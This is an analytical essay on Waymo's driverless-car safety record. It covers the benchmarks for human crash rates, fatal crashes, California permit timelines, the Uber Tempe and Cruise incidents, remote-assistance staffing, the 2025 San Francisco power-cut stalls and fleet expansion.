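Waymo knows exactly how many crashes its cars have had and how many miles they have driven, but it has to estimate the same figures for human drivers. Most of the argument over its results is about those estimates.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts from police crash records and official traffic counts for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses and leaves out freeways. Then it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crowded parts of a city have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It also adjusts for injury crashes that were never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo counts each reported one as about 1.47 crashes.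 It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human rates in those categories are probably a little too low, which makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison.

The Waymo comparison also counts vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, because its robotaxi figure is the number of Waymo cars involved per mile. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 such crashes per million miles, with 3.3 vehicles involved in them. Critics have compared Tesla's robotaxis with the often-quoted human figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. That figure counts crashes, so the comparison makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as it should.

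Waymo's injury rate remains well below the human one under large changes to the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injuries, it would still be 74% lower. The San Francisco benchmark makes a bigger difference, because more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes expected of human drivers come from that market's rate of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area and found a rate of only 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises this to 1.87, and the remaining gap is probably due mostly to Waymo's weighting of its benchmark towards the densest streets. Replacing 6.71 with 1.87 would cut Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. This substitution is harsh on Waymo, since its cars do work the dense streets.

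The published results leave out freeways, and this gap is growing. Waymo has offered freeway rides since late 2025 but says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in these areas happen on interstates and freeways, so the results miss a substantial part of human driving.

### What the critics say

One objection is that Waymo analyses its own safety record. It chose the benchmark, employs most of the researchers and supplies the mileage. Some safety advocates told The Verge that its data are incomplete (Hawkins 2026). Dr. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon quoted in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, compared the results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well, but he also wanted independent verification. In a medical trial, people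 who didn't develop the drug usually monitor the data.

Waymo replies that anyone can redo the work, since it must report its crashes to NHTSA and it publishes its miles and its method. Outsiders have redone much of it. Teoh and colleagues read NHTSA's crash reports up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They also found an injury crash rate 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. They made no assumption about how many crashes humans fail to report, so the agreement didn't come simply from copying Waymo's method.

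Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims across 25.3 million miles than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study does not rely on police records, but it is not independent of Waymo, whose researchers took part.

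All these rate comparisons rely on Waymo's mileage figures, because no national rule requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. This method can cover every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results match Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most. But the mix of crash types can't show whether a company has fewer crashes overall.

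Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes partly from empty seats. In about half of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo. Of those crashes, 19% involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45% when someone was aboard. Having nobody aboard prevents injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving. This matters much less for airbag crashes, since airbags inflate whether or not a seat is occupied, and those crashes fell by the same 82%.

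Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo uses the attentive-driver model in its simulated tests, but can't use it for crash rates on real roads, because nobody records how many miles attentive people drive. The average seems to me the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm only if riders would otherwise have driven about as well as the average person, since a careful, sober driver gains less by switching.

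The criticism I take most seriously is that a Waymo can cause harm without being in a crash itself. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. Two minutes later an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because neither vehicle touched the Waymo and the road was a freeway, although the stopped car clearly contributed to it.

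Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's own mistakes were stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A Waymo in Miami blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes in March 2026 until a truck towed it away. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance by several minutes, a patient can die without any crash for NHTSA to record. Waymo cars have also passed stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said in November 2026 that most of the reported cases came after the software repair, though the company's recall notice listed no collisions. Waymo tracks improper stops and rule violations when it approves software, and publishing those figures would do more to answer the critics than another update on injury crashes.

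### What the record says about deaths

Two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars are on record up to June 2026. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 mph hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco (law firm Hastings & Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*). One was an empty Waymo, and the crash report filed with NHTSA lists its speed as 0 mph (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). On 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The rider fell into the next lane, where another driver ran him over and fled (Boing Boing, 2025).

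These are probably two of Waymo's three serious crashes. The third appears to be a November 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a car fleeing the police ran a red light, struck a Waymo and another car, and then hit two people on the pavement. In all three, the human driver of another vehicle made the error that started the crash.

Nobody can yet say with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's two is not unusually low. A fairer comparison counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes and leaves out freeways. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in about 222 billion miles of human driving, or about six over Waymo's distance. Average human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time,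 so the evidence is suggestive but just short of the usual standard. The 95% range runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. Teoh's figure covers whole urban areas with many faster roads, so six may be too high for the streets Waymo uses.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result on deaths. The 95% fall in serious crashes can't be used as an estimate for deaths, because they probably haven't fallen by as much. If they had, the expected number of fatal crashes would be about 0.3, and there would be only about a 4% chance of two or more. A smaller fall makes sense because a car stopped at a red light can't avoid being hit by a driver doing 98 mph.

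One could instead count only deaths that a Waymo's own driving caused, and there seem to have been none. The human figure would then have to include only crashes that the human driver caused. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were at fault, they would be expected to cause three such crashes, and a record of none would again be right at the edge of 95% confidence.

The total will change soon. In November 2026 two Waymo cars were involved in a crash in Phoenix that left one person with life-threatening injuries, and police were still investigating (Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). A crash in Scottsdale that June, in which an SUV travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt, may also be added to the serious cases, which Waymo counts only once a police report confirms the severity. If Waymo keeps driving 50 million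 miles a quarter and has no further fatal crash, it would pass RAND's stricter test, at 578 million miles, around the end of 2027. One more death would raise the requirement to about 711 million miles and delay that by about eight months.

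## Accidents, permits and public trust

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, when the company had driven only a few million driverless miles. John Reynolds, one of the CPUC's commissioners, said in the press release that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" (autonomous vehicles) against human drivers (CPUC 2023). So regulators didn't wait for the proof that premise 4 demands. The first half of premise 5, that a system good enough to run will soon get permission, held in most places where a company asked. But two accidents did lasting damage to the companies involved, and in both cases the company's conduct mattered at least as much as the driving fault.

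### Who gives permission

No federal agency licenses robotaxis. NHTSA sets safety standards for the design of vehicles and can act on defects, while the states regulate how people drive them. A robotaxi's driver is software built into the vehicle, so it isn't obvious whether NHTSA or the states are responsible for it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, raised this problem in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). By then NHTSA had published three rounds of guidance on automated vehicles but no safety standard for driving software. It had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, and 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California.

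The states filled the gap in different ways. In Arizona, an order by the governor that took effect on 25 August 2015 let companies run automated cars with or without a person inside and required no application. Under a second order, in March 2018, companies running empty cars had to state in writing that they met a few basic requirements. Pennsylvania, where Carnegie Mellon had built its self-driving van, still ruled out driverless service in 2019 because its vehicle code required a driver in the car. New York still required a person behind the wheel in 2025.

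In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. According to California DMV (2021), an applicant for commercial service must specify where and in what conditions its cars can drive, show $5 million in insurance or bond, and certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe. The CPUC then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers, which covers risks such as hostile people outside the car and riders getting into the wrong vehicle. Neither list of requirements includes a maximum crash rate.

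### California's permits in order

California passed its law on automated cars in 2012 and in 2014 adopted rules for testing them with a human at the wheel. Its rules for cars with nobody at the wheel took effect on 2 April 2018, and the California Public Utilities Commission set terms for paid rides in 2020.

| Permission | Agency | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | 2014 | 2015 |
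| Testing with no driver | DMV | 30 October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Unpaid driverless rides | CPUC | 18 November 2022 | 4 June 2021 |
| Commercial use of the cars | DMV | 30 September 2021 | 30 September 2021 |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | 28 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | 10 August 2023 | 2 June 2022 at night, 10 August 2023 at all hours |

Waymo was the first company to get permission to test in California with no driver, which Waymo (2018) described as the product of nearly ten years of testing in the state. The NTSB noted in November 2019, at least a year later, that Waymo had not begun such tests. Cruise was the first to get permission for driverless rides, both unpaid and paid. Its first permit for paid rides, from the CPUC, allowed only 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and not in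 heavy rain or fog.

Cruise was ahead mainly because it asked for permission to do more. *Waymo, Cruise seek permits to charge for autonomous car rides* (Jin and Dave, 2021) compared the two companies' applications to the DMV. Waymo proposed to start with an employee at the wheel and reported about 83,000 autonomous miles in the area it wanted to serve, while Cruise proposed to start with nobody at the wheel and reported 2 million miles in the city. Cruise also had a financial reason to hurry, because SoftBank's Vision Fund had agreed to give it another $1.35 billion once it was ready for commercial service.

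### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted, and an Uber employee was in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit. The car had been travelling at the 45 mph speed limit and hit her at 39 mph.

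The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and kept changing the label until 1.2 seconds before the crash, when it settled on a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It predicted that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

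When the software finally placed her in the car's path, it didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking to guard against false alarms. By the end of the pause the car could no longer avoid her, and in that case Uber had programmed it only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. Uber relied on the employee to brake hard, but the employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

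Better software could have prevented the crash. At that speed, the car needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's braking limits, and it was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman at 290 feet and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's own simulation isn't independent evidence, but the causes it had to remove were specific and it found them within months.

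Developers put a person at the wheel of a test car because they expect the software to fail. Uber had weakened that safeguard. In the autumn of 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars, and the remaining employee also had to log unusual events. A camera filmed the employees, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, but it had never examined the recordings of the woman in the Tempe car. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight and weak safety culture as contributing factors, along with Arizona's light supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

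Uber stopped testing in every city the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It was still testing only on that loop when the NTSB reported in November 2019, and it expected to need four to five years to set up a full safety management system. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, Urmson's company.

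### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath. According to Cruise, the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, as California DMV (2023) recorded in its suspension order.

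Cruise said its car could not have avoided hitting her. Even if that is right, pulling out of traffic afterwards was a clear driving fault. That move is sensible after a scraped door but dangerous after hitting a pedestrian, and the software couldn't distinguish the two.

The company's conduct the next day was a separate failure. Cruise representatives showed video from the car to officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. By the DMV's account, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information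 among the grounds.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its report, published in January 2024, gave a different account of the video. Cruise's staff had played the whole recording in meetings, or tried to, but a poor connection kept officials from seeing the end, and nobody told them what it showed (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the passage). The lawyers found no proof that staff had set out to mislead anyone. They did describe poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

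There are reasons to be careful with both the report and its news coverage. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Luu compared the report with five news stories about it and thought that four of the writers had probably not read it. But even by the lawyers' account, Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman and left officials to discover it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

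Cruise repaired the driving fault much faster than it recovered from the concealment. About five weeks after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay put after such a collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives 10 million miles in about two and a half weeks and 100 million in about six months, so a fleet that large would have to expect such collisions to recur.

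Cruise never reopened its driverless service. On 10 December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Those are commercial reasons, and GM might have given up even without the crash. But Cruise had spent the previous year off the road while Waymo tripled its driverless miles.

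### Every car runs the same policy

The car in the San Francisco collision was operating under Cruise's commercial permit, but the DMV also suspended the company's driverless testing permit, reasoning that the test cars might respond badly to an injured pedestrian too. That inference was reasonable because the cars ran copies of one driving policy. If a human taxi driver had dragged someone 20 feet, the authorities would have dealt with that driver alone, since the crash would have been little evidence about the firm's other drivers. The NTSB found that Uber's other test Volvos also ran the same software as the one in Tempe.

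Because pooling gives all of a company's cars the same software, they also gain or lose permission to operate together. A taxi firm with a thousand drivers loses a thousandth of its capacity when the state takes away one driver's licence, while a robotaxi company can lose all of it in a day. A repair also reaches every car, but it helps only once a regulator believes the company's description of both the fault and the repair. After its meeting with the DMV, Cruise was in a poor position to ask for that trust.

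The suspicion did not spread to other companies. On 11 January 2024, eleven weeks after suspending Cruise, the DMV cleared Waymo to run driverless cars in parts of Los Angeles. The CPUC approved Waymo's plan to carry passengers there 42 days after the company filed it (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Public support is harder to measure. Waymo's application of December 2022 drew 38 letters of support and its application of January 2026 drew 29, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and organisations for blind people. Many of the 2026 letters described Waymo's work with the community, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

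### Cities and emergency vehicles

California's cities have to deal with stalled robotaxis but have no vote on whether to allow them. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport agencies protested Waymo's application, citing cases in which automated cars had blocked traffic. They asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. Most of the incidents involved other companies' cars, but the city said it lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. Los Angeles wanted performance standards before any expansion.

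The commission's staff dismissed San Francisco's objections. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rely only on policy, and the DMV was responsible for judging how safely the cars drive. San Francisco asked for a rehearing, and SFMTA, the city's transport agency, complained that the permit didn't limit the fleet's size or require Waymo to report interference on the streets, but Waymo kept its permit. In 2026 San Diego's transit operator protested that stalled cars would block its trolleys, pointing to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The staff dismissed that protest on similar grounds, but before approving the plan they asked Waymo to explain how it protects riders during such disruptions.

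On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the federal regulator, said that self-driving car companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Newsradio WOOD's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) gave the end of that month as the deadline for changes. The warning went to the whole industry, but Waymo had by far the most driverless cars on American roads. Crash statistics like Waymo's don't count delays to emergency vehicles. San Francisco had asked in 2023 for companies to report their cars' unplanned stops.

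### How much time the permits cost

People often blame regulators for the slow arrival of robotaxis. California is the best place to test this claim, because its rules were among the strictest and both agencies published dates. The filing dates below come from the CPUC's records and from Jin and Dave, except for the date of the first application, which comes from F&I Magazine's *Waymo Applies for Calif. Driverless Vehicle Testing* (2018).

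| Application | Filed | Decided | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, testing with no driver | April 2018 | 30 October 2018 | about 6 |
| Waymo, commercial use | 19 January 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 8.3 |
| Cruise, commercial use | 29 March 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 6.1 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides at night | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 6.9 |
| Waymo, paid rides with a safety driver | 11 November 2021 | 28 February 2022 | 3.6 |
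| Waymo, paid driverless rides | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 7.9 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 1.4 |
| Waymo, San José and nearby | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 1.8 |
| Waymo, San Diego and other areas | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6.5 |

Waymo's three applications on the way to paid driverless rides in San Francisco took 8.3, 3.6 and 7.9 months, or about 20 months in all. That is 11% of the 175 months between the start of Google's project and the last approval. An upper estimate is 31 months, or 18%, which counts all the time from Waymo's first commercial application in January 2021 to August 2023, including months when it had nothing pending at the CPUC for paid service.

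The true delay was probably shorter than 20 months, because Waymo could keep working while it waited. During the last and most important wait, it already had permission to give unpaid driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, so it lost fares but its cars could still gain driverless experience. Waymo also applied for its paid driverless permit 13 months after Cruise did, so regulators weren't holding it back during that year.

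The period before any application was much longer. Waymo first asked California for permission to test with an empty driver's seat more than nine years after the project began, and first applied to run a commercial service after twelve years. The rules may explain part of this, since California had no driverless permits before April 2018 and no terms for paid driverless rides before 2020.

Much of the wait would have remained without those rules, as Arizona shows. Companies could run empty cars there from August 2015, but Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until October 2020, more than five years later. Jin and Dave reported in 2021 that it had also expanded there more slowly than analysts expected. In Texas, a member of the public rode alone in a Google car in 2015, but Waymo's paid service in Austin opened after those in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it needed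 permission from two agencies. Waymo may have chosen Phoenix as its first city partly because of Arizona's light rules, but Phoenix also had wide, quiet streets, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Permits matter more now that the software is ready sooner. The DMV cleared Waymo's cars for San Diego in November 2025, Waymo took more than two months to file its passenger plan, and the CPUC took another six and a half months to approve it. Waymo opened there less than three weeks after the approval, which suggests that the permit was the last thing it was waiting for. But it opened in Tampa, under Florida's lighter rules, at the same time, so it may have planned a joint launch anyway. Where the law requires a person at the wheel, robotaxis have to wait until legislators change it, however well they drive elsewhere.

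## Cars, remote staff, money and each new city

Waymo can copy a new driving policy to thousands of cars in a couple of weeks, but it still has to buy, charge and clean each car and pay people to help when one gets stuck. Under the second half of premise 5, all this follows quickly once a company has permission to operate. Waymo has got money quickly but cars slowly. Its remote staff were overwhelmed on at least one night, and opening a city still takes most of a year.

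### Cars and money

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report by DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500. That month Waymo borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone. It had raised $16 billion from investors earlier in the year, at a valuation of $126 billion (KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters story).

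John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for more than $100,000. If a new car costs $150,000, the 16,000 extra cars would cost $2.4 billion, or about half the loan. Waymo can probably afford the cars, though it also has to pay for depots, chargers and staff.

Building and fitting out the cars is harder. Waymo had 3,871 driverless-capable cars in May 2026 and had added between 130 and 630 by October, or at most about four a day. To reach 8,000 by the end of December, it would need to add about 55 a day from the date of the Semafor report. The 2027 target then requires 33 a day for a year. Waymo's newest vehicle is the Ojai, a van made by Zeekr, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) counted only about 300 in commercial service.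 According to Waymo, a second model, Hyundai's IONIQ 5, was just beginning autonomous tests in July with a specialist aboard.

### A record month in California

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The total was a record, 50% above September 2025, but the weekly rate was only 8% above the previous peak in April. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures, which Waymo has to report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

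Herger's widely quoted estimate that Waymo might give about 4 million rides a month nationally was too high. It assumed 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but California's figures show only slightly more than that for the whole state in its best month. If cars elsewhere were as busy as California's, Waymo would have been giving about 650,000 rides a week in September. Even that is probably too high, because new cities have fewer customers, and it is well short of the million a week that Waymo's co-chief executive promised for the end of the year.

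Between July and September, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California were without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer. The table shows how the change affected the average ride. Its April-to-June figures are calculated from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

| California, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
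|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Miles per ride with a passenger aboard | 3.93 | 4.25 |

Waymo's cars drove 22% further per ride, but the distance with a passenger grew by only 8%, so each ride had to cover more spending on tyres and electricity. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving around new territory before it opened, or that they were badly spread out while freeway service was returning. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. If the fleet did outgrow demand, Waymo already had more cars than it could fill in its largest state that summer, and a fleet five times the size would need new places to work.

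A robotaxi costs less per ride the more rides it gives. Herger counts more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day in September. A $150,000 car that lasts five years costs $82 a day, or about $3.40 a ride. With half as many rides, the cost per ride doubles. Copying the software to another car adds almost nothing to these costs, but the car pays for itself only if enough people nearby want rides.

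Karpathy told Patel that making Waymo economical was "still going to be a slog" because of the cost of running the cars and building up the whole operation. The California record is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since it covers miles and rides, not costs or fares.

### The people outside the car

When a Waymo car asks for remote assistance, its software decides whether to use the agent's answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that agents don't watch cars continuously and don't drive them. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a lane, but Waymo said in February 2026 that they had never done so outside training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph.

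About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time that February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, though news reports sometimes give 70 as the number of people employed.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it covered refused to say how often their remote staff step in. California's records now show that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote help between July and September, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 204 miles. The count may leave out questions that an agent answered while the car kept moving.

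If the same rate held for the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February, its agents would have handled about 117 stops an hour, or one every 36 minutes for each agent. That would be a very light load by call-centre standards, even if many more questions came from moving cars.

These numbers help with Karpathy's remark that Waymo has moved the person somewhere passengers can't see, instead of removing them. Suppose an agent costs $30 an hour. Seventy agents then cost about $50,000 a day, or 88 cents for each of the 57,000 rides Waymo was giving daily. A human taxi driver at the same pay, doing two rides an hour, would cost $15 a ride. On this rough estimate, Waymo had removed about 94% of the driver's labour. (The estimate ignores the people who clean, charge and recover the cars, some of which a human driver does unpaid.)

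Karpathy has a stronger case if he means that the cars still depend on people. Remote stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the need for help grew as fast as the driving. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but if the rate and the staffing ratio hold, 20,000 cars will need about 470 agents on duty and nearly 2,000 on the payroll. Stumpf (2026) also says in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that expansion takes remote staff as well as vans.

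Senator Markey's staff were most worried about the half of Waymo's agents who work abroad. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. The median one-way delay between a car and an overseas agent is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters a great deal when steering a car remotely but very little when responding to a request from a stopped car.

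Markey's report also used the Austin school-bus case to question whether a car will reject dangerous advice. That is a fair criticism, but the agent was in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence about staff abroad.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco. Its policy is to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and this worked for most of the afternoon. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm its choice before it crossed.

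Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

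At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials said there had been 1,593 stoppages. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. The cars stopped roughly once for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

A staff with so much spare time could still fall behind, but almost certainly not because of ordinary questions that arise independently. If a question takes an agent two minutes, 70 agents can answer 2,100 an hour, and the ordinary load of about 117 an hour keeps only about four of them busy at once. When one car meets a dumpster and another a flagman, the chance that more than 70 such questions arrive together is practically zero.

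Suppose 800 cars each send three questions an hour because the traffic lights are out. That makes 2,400 questions, 300 more than the agents can answer. After one hour a new question waits almost nine minutes, and after two hours about 17. The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new questions, but by then hundreds of cars are stopped in the road. The inputs are guesses, and the number of agents on duty that night may have been different, but a small excess over capacity would still produce long waits.

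The cars failed together because they were copies with the same threshold for being unsure, and the power cut pushed them all over it at the same time. Eight hundred human taxi drivers would each have decided for themselves what to do at the dark traffic lights. Some would have driven badly, but none would have had to wait for an answer from the same 70 people.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks were also down that night, so some cars may have been unable to ask for help or receive an answer. Waymo's own account doesn't mention this. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars didn't seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free them in a particular order, a task badly suited to help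 that treats each car as a separate case.

Koopman's description seems right about the cars, though the confirmation rule was part of the policy. More agents or fewer confirmation requests would have shortened the queue. Waymo says it has done both, by improving its staffing for big incidents and sending every car more information about regional power cuts, but at the hearing it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

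Delays caused the city more trouble than the cars' driving did. Slotkin notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, on a day when about 115 Americans would normally die in crashes involving human drivers. But the emergency management department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo knew of 62 stalled cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to collect, and two that emergency workers moved (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). Under a later state law, companies must answer such calls within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. An earthquake would be a harder test because it would disrupt the roads, networks and emergency services at once.

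The same problem played out more slowly on freeways. After several cars drove into closed construction zones, Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere in late May 2026 and began returning to them at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June. If the pause caused the whole drop, Waymo lost about 240,000 rides in the state.

### From Phoenix to Tampa

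The table lists the steps Waymo took to open each city, with dates from its announcements. "Public rides" means driverless rides for people outside the company, usually by invitation at first. For Phoenix, the date is the 2020 opening to everyone, because only a few invited riders had travelled without a driver before then. The numbers of cars are Herger's September figures.

| City | Test driving from | First driverless drives | First public rides | Months from driverless to public | Cars, September 2026 |
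|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 | over 500 |
| San Francisco | 2009 | March 2022 | late 2022 | about 8 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | early 2023 | March 2024 | about 12 | over 900 |
| Austin | 2015, again from 2023 | March 2024 (one ride in 2015) | March 2025 | 12 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 2024 | early 2025 | June 2025 | about 5 | over 200 |
| Miami | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 | over 200 |
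| Dallas | 2025 | late 2025 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 | 100 |
| Houston | 2025 | late 2025 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 | over 50 |
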